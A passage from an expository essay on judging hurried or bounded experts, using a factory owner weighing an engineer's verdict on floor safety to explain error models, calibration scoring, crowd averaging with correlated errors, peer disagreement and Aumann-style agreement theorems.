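In the colour game, a speaker had to describe one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out, and the models had to work out which colour the speaker meant. The budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the listener would understand a word. The table's figures come from models that grouped the players by skill. When the researchers grouped the games by difficulty instead, inferring budgets did slightly worse than using the Boltzmann model. In chess, the budget was the number of positions examined, and the rival model adjusted how much players relied on search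 versus habit.

The inferred budgets did vary in sensible ways. They were larger for stronger chess players, against stronger opponents and under longer time limits, and the weakest players of the colour game seemed to do no reasoning about the listener. So the method may be more useful for estimating how much someone has computed than for predicting their next move. These experiments did not test whether the method helps a listener decide how far to trust an expert.

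### Telling errors from goals

Behaviour alone can't show what someone was trying to do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for a very general case. They describe a person by a goal and a planner, the process that turns the goal into actions. For any goal and any behaviour, some planner turns that goal into that behaviour, because a planner could produce the behaviour while ignoring the goal. More observation doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

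Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation also fails, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habits. Another is that they want to do exactly what they do at every moment. A third is that they want the opposite and always choose the worst option. Each takes little more to describe than the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation, such as that an engineer wants safe floors but hurries, takes longer to describe. Reversing both its goal and its planner also gives an explanation that is about as simple and fits the behaviour just as well.

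Suppose the engineer approves nearly every floor when she is rushed. She may be leaving out the load under the feet, or she may have done the full calculation and want to please her clients. For a factual question, the owner can partly avoid having to work out which. He can learn how her "safe" relates to the full-computation answer from old jobs that someone later calculated in full, and the correction is the same under either explanation. The explanation matters once he changes the conditions, because an extra hour will help if she is leaving things out but not if she is trying to please him. It also matters if he asks her where to put the press, because her advice depends on what she thinks is worth paying for as well as on the strength of the floor.

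Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions that observation can't supply. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. The successful models all make them. Jacob and colleagues assumed that chess players want to win, and Evans and colleagues allowed only a short list of flaws. The owner can reasonably assume that a licensed engineer wants the floors she approves to be safe.

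The goals of someone who is still learning are harder to infer, because their early choices reflect methods they later give up. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this problem for learners whose average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, and for learners whose choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern. They prove that some inference methods recover the learner's goals with guaranteed accuracy, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

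### Detailed models that are wrong

A detailed model of someone's errors can do worse than a crude one. In the simulated mazes, a model in which every agent looked 20 steps ahead predicted 16 per cent of moves, and one in which no agent looked ahead predicted 5 per cent. The Boltzmann model, which does not represent search, predicted 20 per cent. The owner runs the same risk if he assumes that the engineer imagined 50 scenarios when she imagined 5.

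But crude models can also fail. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. With a model that treats all mistakes as random noise, we could predict this person's behaviour well and still conclude that they want to smoke. Random mistakes should average out, so a mistake repeated every day looks like a preference.

If the owner is unsure which model is right, he can average their corrections. Suppose he hears a report of 80 per cent and thinks the engineer is equally likely to have used 5 or 50 scenarios. He can average the two corrected figures, 67 and 78, to get 72. He can also set aside some of the engineer's old reports, fit each model to the rest and see which better predicts the ones he set aside. If the detailed model does no better, he loses little by using the log-odds correction.

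The detailed model is most useful when conditions change. If the owner knows only the size of her noise after ten minutes, he can't work out what it will be after an hour. If he knows that she imagines one scenario every two minutes, he can predict that an hour will give her 30 instead of 5, and that a report of 80 per cent should then move his own probability to 76 per cent instead of 67. But if all 30 scenarios leave out the vibration, he will have become more confident without learning anything about the vibration.

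## Measuring an expert's error, and the errors experts share

So far the owner has guessed the engineer's bias b and noise σ. He can measure them if her office has kept her ten-minute reports and someone later did the full calculation for some of the same floors.

### Scoring old reports

Suppose that on 16 such floors her quick reports were on average 0.5 higher in log-odds than the full answers, and the differences had a standard deviation of 2. These are his estimates of b and σ. The estimate of b is uncertain, because the average of 16 differences has a standard error of 2/√16, or 0.5, so an engineer with no bias could easily have produced an average of 0.5. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 400 floors.

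If her record is short, he should pull his estimate of her bias towards the average for comparable engineers. Suppose their biases average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across engineers. Her record and the group's are then equally informative about her, so he should estimate her bias at 0.35, halfway between the group's 0.2 and her record's 0.5. This applies the same log-odds correction to her bias instead of her answer.

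The same reasoning works if he only counts right and wrong verdicts. Suppose comparable experts are right about 80 per cent of the time, and he represents this by a Beta(8,2) prior, which has the same effect as ten earlier verdicts of which eight were right. If a new expert has got 11 out of 20 right, his estimate of her accuracy is

(8 + 11)/(10 + 20) = 63%,

not 55 per cent. With 110 right out of 200 it would be 56 per cent, because a long record outweighs the prior. The strength of the prior should come from how much comparable experts differ. Beta(8,2) implies a standard deviation of 12 percentage points between them. If they differed by only 6 points, 11 out of 20 would look more like bad luck, and the estimate would be 72 per cent.

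Often nobody has done the full calculation, and the owner knows only whether each floor held. He can still use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the floor held and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better. A report of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the floor holds and 0.81 if it fails. But the score combines computational error with the information gap, so a perfect reasoner can score badly because of hidden rust.

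He should compare only reports made under similar time limits and on floors of similar difficulty. Suppose one engineer correctly judges 90 per cent of easy floors and 60 per cent of hard ones, and a better engineer correctly judges 95 and 65 per cent. If the first sees 80 easy floors and 20 hard ones, and the second sees 20 easy and 80 hard, their overall records are 84 and 71 per cent, and the better engineer looks worse. All these estimates assume that an expert's accuracy stays the same over time.

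### Asking the same question twice

The owner can measure part of her noise without knowing any right answers. He gives her the same drawings twice, a few weeks apart and with the names removed, so that she won't remember what she said. Her two reports are θ + b + e₁ and θ + b + e₂, where θ is the full-computation answer and b is the error common to both reports. Subtracting one from the other leaves e₁ − e₂. If the two errors are independent, the variance of this difference is twice that of a single error, so he halves the variance to estimate her noise.

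Suppose she gives 90 and then 70 per cent for one floor, 60 and 85 for another, 95 and 80 for a third, and 50 and 75 for a fourth. The squared differences in log-odds average 1.81. Half of that is 0.90, so σ, its square root, is about 0.95.

That is well below the 2 he got from the full calculations, and both figures can be right. Her shortcut may overrate long, thin floors and underrate short ones. Over many floors these errors average zero, so they don't affect b. But she makes the same error about the same floor on Monday and Thursday, so the repeat test can't detect it and gives only a minimum for σ.

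Most of a person's error can recur each time they answer the same question. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, asked 64 people how likely it was that one American city had a larger population than another, and returned to each pair of cities four times. A person's answers on different occasions had an average correlation of 0.66. Single answers had a mean Brier score of 0.252, slightly worse than the 0.25 anyone would get by always answering 50 per cent. Averaging two answers from the same person lowered the score only to 0.250, while averaging one answer from each of two people lowered it to 0.234.

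### Checking whether related answers fit together

A listener can also look for inconsistencies between an expert's answers. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, measured incoherence as the distance between the probabilities a person gives and the nearest set that obeys the laws of probability. For the engineer who gave 70 per cent for "hold" and 40 for "fail", the nearest set is 65 and 35. Changing her answers to these is guaranteed to reduce their total squared error, but only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.245 if the floor holds and from 0.85 to 0.845 if it fails.

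Incoherence may be more useful for deciding whom to trust. Collins and colleagues reanalysed two sets of data. In one, 58 students gave probabilities for groups of related statements, such as that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. In the other, 2,858 people used statistics they were given to work out probabilities about two species of turtle. Collins and colleagues then averaged the answers, giving more weight to people whose answers were more coherent. Compared with a plain average, this cut the mean error by up to 21.4 per cent for general knowledge and 38.0 per cent for the turtles. These are the best results from many combinations of weighting rule and group size, so anyone choosing a rule in advance should expect a smaller improvement.

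Most of the benefit came from weighting each answer by how coherent the person was on that question. Weighting by coherence on other questions helped much less. For general knowledge, it barely helped when people saw related statements one after another, and helped only slightly when other questions came in between. It helped more with the turtles, where every question required the same skill.

Collins and colleagues suggest that coherence signals accuracy for different reasons in the two tasks. The turtle problems gave people everything they needed to calculate the answer, so anyone who broke the laws of probability had made a computational error. In the moon example, a person who knows that Armstrong was first will say 100, 0 and 100 per cent without thinking about the laws of probability. People who don't know are unlikely to give consistent answers by luck when dozens of other questions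 separate the statements.

But some inaccurate people are perfectly coherent. Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 50 per cent to everything. Under the strongest weighting, groups of 100 in one version of the task did slightly worse than groups of 25, because larger groups were more likely to include one of these people, whose answers then received a great deal of weight. Someone who is certain of a wrong answer can also be coherent. So can an engineer who leaves vibration out of every answer, and a coherence check that can catch mistakes in how she combined her figures can't reveal that omission.

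### Advisers who admit ignorance

If the owner has neither a record nor time for tests, he might look at whether the engineer ever says "I don't know". Skipper (2020), in *The Humility Heuristic*, argues that people worth trusting admit to what they don't know. Write Tp for the adviser asserting p, and Hq for the adviser admitting that they don't know whether q is true. The rule is

P(p | Tp and Hq) > P(p | Tp).

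An adviser's assertion of a claim p is better evidence for p when the adviser has admitted ignorance about something else. Skipper proves that this holds under three conditions: the admission makes the adviser less likely to assert p if p is false, it isn't evidence against p, and it doesn't make the adviser less likely to assert p overall. These conditions are sufficient, but not all of them are necessary.

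How much an admission of ignorance raises trust in an adviser depends on how much more often careful advisers make one than bluffers do. Suppose half of all engineers are careful and half bluff, and half of all floors are sound. Both kinds of engineer call 90 per cent of sound floors safe, but careful engineers call only 10 per cent of weak floors safe, while bluffers call 50 per cent safe. If an unknown engineer says a floor is safe, the owner's confidence that it is sound rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If careful engineers admit ignorance on some other question 60 per cent of the time and bluffers 20 per cent, an admission raises the owner's confidence further, to 82 per cent. If the rates are 60 and 50 per cent, it rises only to 76 per cent. Skipper claims only that confidence usually increases, and does not estimate by how much.

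Skipper also describes exceptions, such as a friend who says that Paris is the capital of France but admits to not knowing the capital of Italy. The admission suggests that the friend is confused about geography or isn't being serious. Limited computation produces a similar exception. If the engineer says that the floor is safe but admits she doesn't know what the vibration will do, her calculation is incomplete, and the owner should trust her verdict less. An admission about another subject, such as the state of the roof, is better evidence of her general caution.

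The rule doesn't cover hedged answers such as "I think it will hold, but I might be wrong", which Skipper counts as weaker claims, not assertions. The argument for the rule is theoretical and includes no data on how often real advisers fit the conditions. If clients started to reward admissions, bluffers could learn to make a few harmless ones.

### Bias, information and noise

A bad score doesn't show what went wrong. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates the effects of bias, information and noise on forecasting error. Its example is a forecaster who has to predict whether two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. With no information, the right forecast is 25 per cent. Someone who sees the first toss should say 50 per cent after heads and 0 after tails, and this variation comes from information. A forecaster who believes that the coin lands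 heads 60 per cent of the time has a bias. One who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first also switches between 50 and 0, but this variation is noise, because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

For real events, the model imagines a total Z* of all the signals, past and future, that bear on the event. The event happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster's own reading of the signals is Z. With the variance of Z* set at 1,

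bias = average of Z − average of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*.

Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means knowing everything. Nobody can separate bias from noise in a single forecast, but forecasts of many events make it possible.

The researchers applied the model to a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people estimated the chances of events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for the European Union. Organisers named the top 2 per cent each year "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. Thirty days before the answers were known, untrained individuals had a mean Brier score of 0.19 and superforecasters 0.08 on the same questions. The table shows how the model explains the difference:

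| Part | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Cut in untrained Brier score from matching superforecasters | Cut from making this part perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 | 15.0% | 24.5% |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | 8.1% | 20.2% |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | 23.5% | 54.7% |

The value of improving one part depends on the state of the others, so the researchers averaged over every order in which the parts could improve. Across six such comparisons, eliminating noise would have cut the weaker group's score by about half, and eliminating bias and missing information would have cut it by about a quarter each. A tutorial that warned individuals about common biases also worked almost entirely by reducing noise.

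More computation can reduce noise, bias and missing information, the three parts of a forecaster's error in this model. It reduces noise if she repeats the calculation and catches slips, and bias if she adds a step that she always leaves out. It can also reduce missing information without new evidence, because the model counts only the signals she uses as information. A data sheet she has but hasn't read therefore counts as missing information, and another hour's work could fix that.

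The model also assumes forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. Satopää and colleagues show that if the engineer knows her quick work is noisy and moderates her figure to allow for it, her forecasts will look exactly like those of someone with no noise but less information. The model also counts overconfidence as noise, although it is a systematic error that a listener could correct. So the figure of one half isn't an estimate of how much error comes from hurried thinking, which the tournament did not measure.

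The tournament also shows a danger in publishing scores. In the last days before a question closed, superforecasters became too sure that nothing would change. The researchers suspect that some were competing for first place. Someone who believes the chance of a change is 5 per cent but reports 0.5 per cent will usually gain a little and occasionally lose a lot, which can be a good gamble for someone who cares only about winning. An owner who hires whichever engineer tops a ranking could encourage the same behaviour.

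### Cooke's test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for weighting experts whose past records are unavailable. The organiser asks each expert the real question, along with test questions from the same field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. An engineer might estimate the loads at which 20 old beams failed in a laboratory. For each beam she gives a low, a middle and a high figure, which she thinks the true load has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance, respectively, of falling below.

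If she is well calibrated, about one of the 20 true values should fall below her low figure, nine between the low and the middle, nine between the middle and the high, and one above the high. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least as far from this pattern by chance. Her information score is higher if her ranges are narrow. Cooke multiplies the two scores to get her weight, and may set it to zero if her calibration score is below a cutoff. Calibration scores usually differ between experts far more than information scores do, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration.

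The method has been used widely in practice, but people disagree about whether it beats giving every expert the same weight. Early comparisons often scored the weighted answers on the same test questions that had set the weights, which favours the method. In 2008 Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, left out one question at a time, set the weights from the rest and scored the weighted answer on the question left out. He found no reliable advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that this procedure is unfair to his method, because leaving out a question on which an expert did badly gives that expert more weight in predicting that same question. Later studies that held back larger groups of questions mostly favoured his weights, but by less than the early comparisons had.

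How well a test measures a bounded expert's error depends largely on how closely the test resembles the job. If the engineer has an hour for the test questions but ten minutes for the floor, or if the test beams are easy and the floor is near its limit, the weight given to her judgment will reflect accuracy that she can't reproduce on the job.

### Ten engineers with the same shortcut

Equal weights may be good enough if the owner can simply ask more engineers. Averaging helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose n engineers each have an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

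σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

With independent errors it would be σ²/n. The n engineers are therefore worth n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones.

| Engineers | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the average of ten engineers' reports is only as accurate as the average of 2.7 independent ones, and adding more engineers can't raise that figure above 3.3. Each engineer's error on a given floor has a part that they all share and a part of her own. If σ is 2 and ρ is 0.3, the total variance of 4 consists of a shared 1.2 and a private 2.8. Averaging shrinks the private part towards zero but leaves the shared part unchanged, because it is the same in every report.

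Engineers from the same school may all treat the press as an evenly spread load. On a floor where this shortcut matters, they will all be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement will look like confirmation. If the shortcut also makes them too optimistic on average over all floors, averaging their estimates doesn't reduce that bias, and ρ doesn't include it.

This affects whether the owner should hire more engineers or pay one to work longer. On these numbers, however many ten-minute engineers he hires, their average report will have an error with a standard deviation of at least 1.1, compared with the 1.0 he earlier assumed for one engineer working for a day. With his original prior, his probability should be about 76 per cent if ten hurried engineers report 90 per cent on average, and about 78 if an unlimited number do. If one engineer reports 90 after a full day, it should be 79.

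For a second opinion, it can also be better to ask a less accurate engineer who uses a different method. Suppose the first engineer's error variance is 4. If her report is averaged with that of an equally accurate colleague whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with hers, the variance of the average is 3.2. If it is averaged instead with the report of a less accurate engineer, whose error variance is 6 but whose errors are independent of hers, the variance is 2.5.

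The owner can estimate ρ from old floors for which he has both engineers' reports and the full answers. The correlation between the reports isn't enough, because two good engineers will often agree just by being right.

### When an average is too cautious

If ten engineers each say 70 per cent, the best estimate may be above or below 70, depending on how they reached that figure. Suppose two inspectors both start at even odds. One taps the beams, the other tests a sample of the steel, and each finds evidence that takes her to 70 per cent. If the findings are independent, their log-odds of 0.85 each add together, and someone who knows both findings should be at 84 per cent. Averaging the two estimates ignores that each inspector has evidence the other lacks. If both had read the same drawings and done the same calculation, the second estimate would add no evidence to the first.

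Ariely and colleagues draw on a theorem about averaging the confidence of a very large number of people. If people's underlying confidence in a statement is independent given whether the statement is true, and some milder conditions hold, then with enough people an average above 50 per cent makes the statement almost certainly true, even if the average is only 60. If they all have the same information and differ only by random error, the average settles at their common opinion, which may be wrong. Real groups fall between these two cases. In data from 60 Swedish students who answered questions about countries and capitals, the correlation between two people's answers averaged 0.40, and the group average was on the right side of 50 per cent for about 95 per cent of statements.

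Noise also tends to pull high average probabilities down and low ones up, because a forecaster whose proper answer is 97 per cent can err upwards by only 3 points but downwards by much more. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, recommend converting the probabilities to a scale without limits before averaging, as the log-odds correction does. They found that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. But averaging treats all disagreement as noise, so it can discard information that only one person has. If four engineers say 90 per cent and a fifth says 5 because she has noticed a cracked column, the average is 73 and the median is 90, and neither makes proper use of her observation.

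An average can also be too cautious when each expert has already corrected for the noise in her own hurried calculation. Suppose ten engineers each calculate 90 per cent and report 65, making the same correction the owner would make to one hurried report. That correction is right for a single calculation, but averaging ten removes much of the noise, so 65 is too low. If the engineers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the owner should raise the estimate to 76. He should also arrive at 76 if they report the uncorrected 90.

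He also needs to be sure that they answered the same question. One engineer might give the beams a 90 per cent chance of holding, and another might give the columns the same chance. If the floor needs both, and beam and column failures are independent, the floor has an 81 per cent chance of holding.

The best way to decide how far to adjust an average is to check how earlier averages turned out. If floors with an average report near 70 per cent held 80 per cent of the time, the next such average should be raised to about 80. The record of individual reports can't replace the record of averages. In the study of American cities, individuals were clearly overconfident, but the averages of 32 or more people were close to calibrated, so making those averages more extreme would have made them worse.

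## When your own reasoning contradicts the expert

Two friends split a restaurant bill evenly, tip included. Each works out the shares in their head, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Both have read the same bill, so neither lacks information, and at least one has miscalculated. The philosopher David Christensen uses this case to ask how far people should change their minds when someone who reasons as well as they do gets a different answer. The factory owner has the same problem if he works through the drawings himself and concludes that the floor is too weak for the press.

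### Who is more likely to be right

Let p be the chance that you get such a sum right, and q the chance that your friend does. If your mistakes are independent, the chance that you are right and she is wrong is p(1 − q), and the chance of the reverse is q(1 − p). If exactly one of you is right, the odds in your favour are

[p/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − q)].

If you and the expert disagree and are each right 95 per cent of the time, both answers are equally likely to be right, and it makes no difference that one of them is yours. If you have checked your answer with a method that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the odds are about 53 to 1 in your favour. If the expert has checked hers equally well, the odds are even again.

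Suppose the owner judges 80 per cent of such floors correctly after a weekend with a handbook, and an engineer judges 99 per cent correctly when she takes a full day. If they disagree about whether a floor is safe, the odds are about 25 to 1 that she is right. If she takes only ten minutes and judges 85 per cent correctly, the odds fall to about 1.4 to 1. Disagreement also suggests that the floor may be hard to judge, in which case both of them are less reliable than usual.

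### Setting aside the disputed reasoning

Elga (2007) defends the equal weight view in *Reflection and Disagreement*. On this view, when you find that an epistemic peer disagrees with you, you should think you are no more likely to be right than she is. An epistemic peer is someone you think is as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagree.

In Elga's main argument, two friends judge a long series of horse races. Suppose one of them is 70 per cent confident of being right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, that friend would expect to have been right about 70 times, and so would be confident of being the better judge. But neither friend has seen any official results, and comparing their answers can't show whose are more accurate, so the 70 per cent confidence was unjustified from the start.

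Christensen also describes a version of the restaurant case in which one friend thinks each share of a modest dinner is $28 and the other says $280. The first friend can surely dismiss the second answer. Elga agrees, because under the equal weight view, how much weight you give your friend's answer depends on the circumstances of the disagreement. Before doing the sum, you might think that you and your friend are equally reliable, but that if her answer struck you as absurd, she would probably be the one who was wrong. The odds become even again if she finds your answer just as absurd and each of you has been right in about half of your past disputes of this kind.

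The circumstances may include how much scratch paper each of you had, how much coffee you had drunk and how confident you were. They can't include every step of your calculation, because judging those steps would mean doing the disputed sum again. Christensen makes a similar demand, often called independence, that your grounds for discounting someone's opinion must not depend on the reasoning she disputes. The owner may discount the engineer's verdict because she had only ten minutes, but not merely because his own calculation gives a different answer.

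The philosopher Thomas Kelly replies that the evidence itself still counts. If the drawings support one answer and only one person has read them correctly, the two are not in the same position, even though each feels sure. In the strongest form of this reply, which Elga calls the right-reasons view, the person who assessed the evidence correctly may keep their opinion and the other should change theirs. In later work, Kelly holds that people should take account of both the original evidence and each other's opinions.

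Kelly has a good argument against simply splitting the difference. Suppose the drawings support a 20 per cent chance that the floor will hold, but the owner and the engineer carelessly estimate 70 and 90 per cent. Compromising on 80 doesn't make their opinion reasonable, because neither has responded properly to the drawings.

### Information or computation

The owner should first check whether he and the engineer are using the same evidence. If he has seen rust that the drawings don't show, he doesn't have to choose between their answers. Elga says that to treat an adviser as a guru is to adopt the opinion she would have if she knew what you know:

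P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X).

Here P stands for the listener's probabilities, P′ for the adviser's and X for the listener's extra information. Elga's example is a forecaster who expects no rain because she doesn't know that someone has been seeding the clouds. The owner can ask the engineer what her figure would be if the beams were rusty. Her answer would correct only for missing information, not for shortcuts in her calculation.

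When two people have the same evidence and only their computation differs, Kelly is right that the evidence supports one of the answers better. But neither person can use the advice "keep your answer if you calculated correctly", because someone who makes a mistake usually thinks they calculated correctly. Until someone checks the answers, the owner does better to compare how reliable the two methods are, as Elga and Christensen recommend.

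Your reasoning matters again when it produces something easy to check. Suppose a friend has divided 8,633 by all 24 primes below its square root and says it is prime, while you say it equals 89 × 97. Checking your claim takes one multiplication, which is much less likely to go wrong than 24 divisions, so you can trust your answer without assuming that your search was better than hers. Likewise, if the owner thinks the floor is unsafe because of one overloaded beam, he and the engineer can check that beam. He has no such short proof if he thinks the floor is safe.

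Critics object that the equal weight view would leave people with no convictions, since clever friends disagree about almost everything. Elga answers that people seldom count their opponents as peers on questions such as abortion. Someone who rejects a friend's views on souls, rights and medical treatment already has reason, from her own perspective, to doubt the friend's judgement about abortion. This reply helps less with questions about arithmetic or beams, where a person can assess someone's skill without first settling the disputed question. The equal weight view therefore applies most strongly to disputes about computation.

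### Treating your own calculation as a report

The owner can put his own calculation into the log-odds correction as a second noisy report. Suppose that he started with no view about the floor, with the same spread of expectations as before (τ = 1.5). The engineer's ten-minute answer is 90 per cent, with a noise of 2. His own calculation gives 30 per cent. If the two errors are independent, his credence should depend on how noisy his own work is:

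| Noise (σ) in the owner's calculation | Owner's credence that the floor will hold |
|---|---|
| He makes no calculation | 65% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 1 | 46% |

Equal weight means a σ of 2, the same as hers. The result is 57 per cent rather than 60, the average of 30 and 90, because the correction works in log-odds and also pulls towards his original view.

The starting view must be the one he held before he calculated. If he uses his 30 per cent as the prior instead, with the same τ, the formula weights it like a report with a noise of 1.5. That gives his own work more weight than the engineer's, though he hasn't checked whether it should have more.

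### When two opinions reinforce each other

When two people agree, they sometimes have reason to become more confident than either was alone. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran and colleagues have proposed a multiplicative rule that allows this. If the two credences are p and q, the combined credence is

pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

Combining opinions of 70 and 80 per cent gives 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), or about 90 per cent. The rule adds the two log-odds, so an opinion of 50 per cent leaves the other person's unchanged.

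That is the right answer for people like the two inspectors, who started at even odds and found separate evidence. Two people who started from other odds must avoid counting their starting point twice. Suppose both know that four in five floors in the town would hold. One examines the beams and ends up at 70 per cent, while the other examines the columns and stays at 80. The column inspection added nothing, so their combined credence should be 70 per cent. They get this by adding their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds of the 80 per cent they both started with.

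The rule double-counts evidence that two people share. If two engineers work from the same drawings and give estimates of 70 and 80 per cent, at least one has made an error. The owner has to use these two imperfect attempts to estimate the one answer that full computation would give.

Independent calculations of this kind can still reinforce each other, though less strongly than separate evidence. Suppose two engineers each work on the same drawings for a day, with independent errors and a noise of 1. If one reports 80 per cent, the owner's estimate should be about 70 per cent. If the other also reports 80, the owner should raise his estimate to about 74, because the first figure is now less likely to be a slip. If many more engineers also reported 80, his estimate would approach 80 but never pass it, since the drawings support only 80. If the second engineer had reported 70, the owner's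 estimate would have stayed at about 70, far below the 90 that the multiplicative rule gives. Any errors the engineers share would weaken the reinforcement further.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

So far, the owner has heard the engineer's opinion once. The two could also keep exchanging figures, each taking account of the other's last one. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners who know each other's opinions can't continue to disagree.

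The theorem requires a common prior, meaning the two people would have the same credences if they had the same information. It also requires common knowledge of their opinions, which means each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Both must be honest and correctly calculate what their evidence implies.

Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, explain the proof with two witnesses, John and Mary, who see a car speeding away. Suppose it is common knowledge that John thinks the car is five years old and Mary thinks it is three. John may have a good view of the car or know a lot about cars, but in every situation where this is common knowledge, his estimate is five. So if he knew only that he was in one of these situations, he would still say five. By the same argument, Mary would say three. But they would then have the same information, so with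 a common prior they would have to give the same estimate, which contradicts the assumption that their estimates differ.

An example adapted from Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows how two people can reach agreement by exchanging estimates. Suppose a floor's chance of holding is (2x + y)/3, where x is 1 if the beams are sound and 0 if not, and y is the same for the columns. Each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The engineer knows that the beams are sound, so she says 83 per cent. The owner knows that the columns are unsound, so he starts at 33 per cent. He infers from her figure that the beams are sound and moves to 67. She then infers that the columns are unsound, since otherwise he would have said 100, and she moves to 67 as well.

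Two people can agree without having combined what they know. If each of them sees a different one of two coin tosses, and the question is whether the tosses match, both will say 50 per cent however many times they exchange figures. Together they have enough information to answer the question, but neither can tell from the other's figure which result the other saw.

Perfect Bayesians also change their minds in a way that people rarely do. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives a 5 per cent chance to useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she puts it at 90. Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to average 90 per cent, because he now has her conclusion as well as his own evidence. In real arguments, people can usually predict that the other person will stay on their own side.

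### Why people still disagree

Some of Aumann's assumptions matter less than they seem to. Cowen and Hanson explain that John and Mary need only be mutually aware that John's estimate is at least as high as Mary's. If they are nearly certain of each other's honesty, their estimates must still be close. They also don't need to know every logical truth, if the possibilities they consider can include some that further reasoning would rule out, like those on Hacking's list.

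The common prior matters much more. Without it, two people can have the same information and still disagree, so exchanging opinions may not lead them to agree. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, argues that people can't easily justify a disagreement by saying they have different priors. If two Bayesians agree enough about where their priors came from, they must have the same priors. For example, an owner who thinks he is pessimistic about floors only because of his upbringing has little reason to think his upbringing made him more accurate.

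People may also underrate each other's reasoning. In an experiment reported in *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012), participants kept disagreeing even when they had enough information to agree. They used information that the researchers gave them directly but discounted information they had to infer from other people's actions. Andreoni and Mylovanov suggest that participants were too sceptical of other people's decision-making. Some scepticism of a hurried expert is reasonable, because her answer may not fully reflect what she knows.

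### Hanson on average errors

Robin Hanson's *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003) extends the argument to people with limited computation. A Bayesian wannabe wants their estimates to be as close as possible to a perfect Bayesian's but can't do all the calculations. Hanson assumes that two wannabes have a common prior and agree that their estimates satisfy some easily computed consistency conditions. They can then knowingly disagree about a fact only if they also disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error.

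Suppose it is common knowledge that the engineer puts the chance that the floor holds at 90 per cent and the owner puts it at 60. Let A be the percentage of all such situations in which the floor holds. On average, her error is 90 − A and his is 60 − A, so their average errors differ by 30 points whatever A is. Each would correct their own figure if they thought its average error was not zero. She must therefore think that A is 90 and that he is 30 points too low, while he must think that A is 60 and that she is 30 points too high.

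A has the same value whichever of the situations they are in, so private evidence about this particular floor can't settle it. In *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, Hanson compares the dispute to one between two people who always use different values for π and know that they do. Neither can explain the difference by private evidence, so it must come from their computations or their priors.

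This gives the owner something more useful to investigate than who feels more certain. He can look for old cases in which hurried engineers said 90 and people like him said 60, and check how many of the floors held. But he may not find enough cases, and calculating the average error from first principles could be harder than analysing the floor. Aaronson also points out that Hanson's result does not give two people who agree about their average errors a procedure for reaching agreement on the original question.

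Cowen and Hanson give another reason to listen to someone with the same evidence. A person's conclusion depends partly on their style of analysis, their assumptions and what they have recently been thinking about. If they can't tell which way of thinking is most reliable, they should trust the average conclusion from several ways of thinking more than the one they happened to reach. The engineer's opinion can therefore be worth having even if the owner has read all the same drawings.

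### Aaronson on the cost of agreement

Aumann's theorem leaves open how long two people would have to talk. Aaronson studies approximate agreement, in which their estimates differ by no more than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With a common prior, two Bayesians who take turns announcing their estimates need at most

1/(δε²)

messages. For example, they need at most 64 to have a three-in-four chance of agreeing to within 25 percentage points, and at most 1,000 to have a nine-in-ten chance of agreeing to within 10. The bound doesn't depend on how much each of them knows. Simplified messages of "high", "medium" or "low" are also enough, though the bound is then larger by a constant factor.

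The proof tracks the average square of their estimates. Someone who knows nothing about a coin toss always puts the chance of heads at 0.5, and the square of that is 0.25. Someone who has seen the coin says 0 or 1, and the average square is 0.5. The increase of 0.25 is the average squared difference between the two estimates. In the same way, when Bob hears Alice's estimate and adds his own evidence, the average square of his new estimate exceeds the average square of hers by the average squared difference between them. As long as there is at least a δ chance that their estimates differ by more than ε, each message adds more than δε² to the average square. An average square can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

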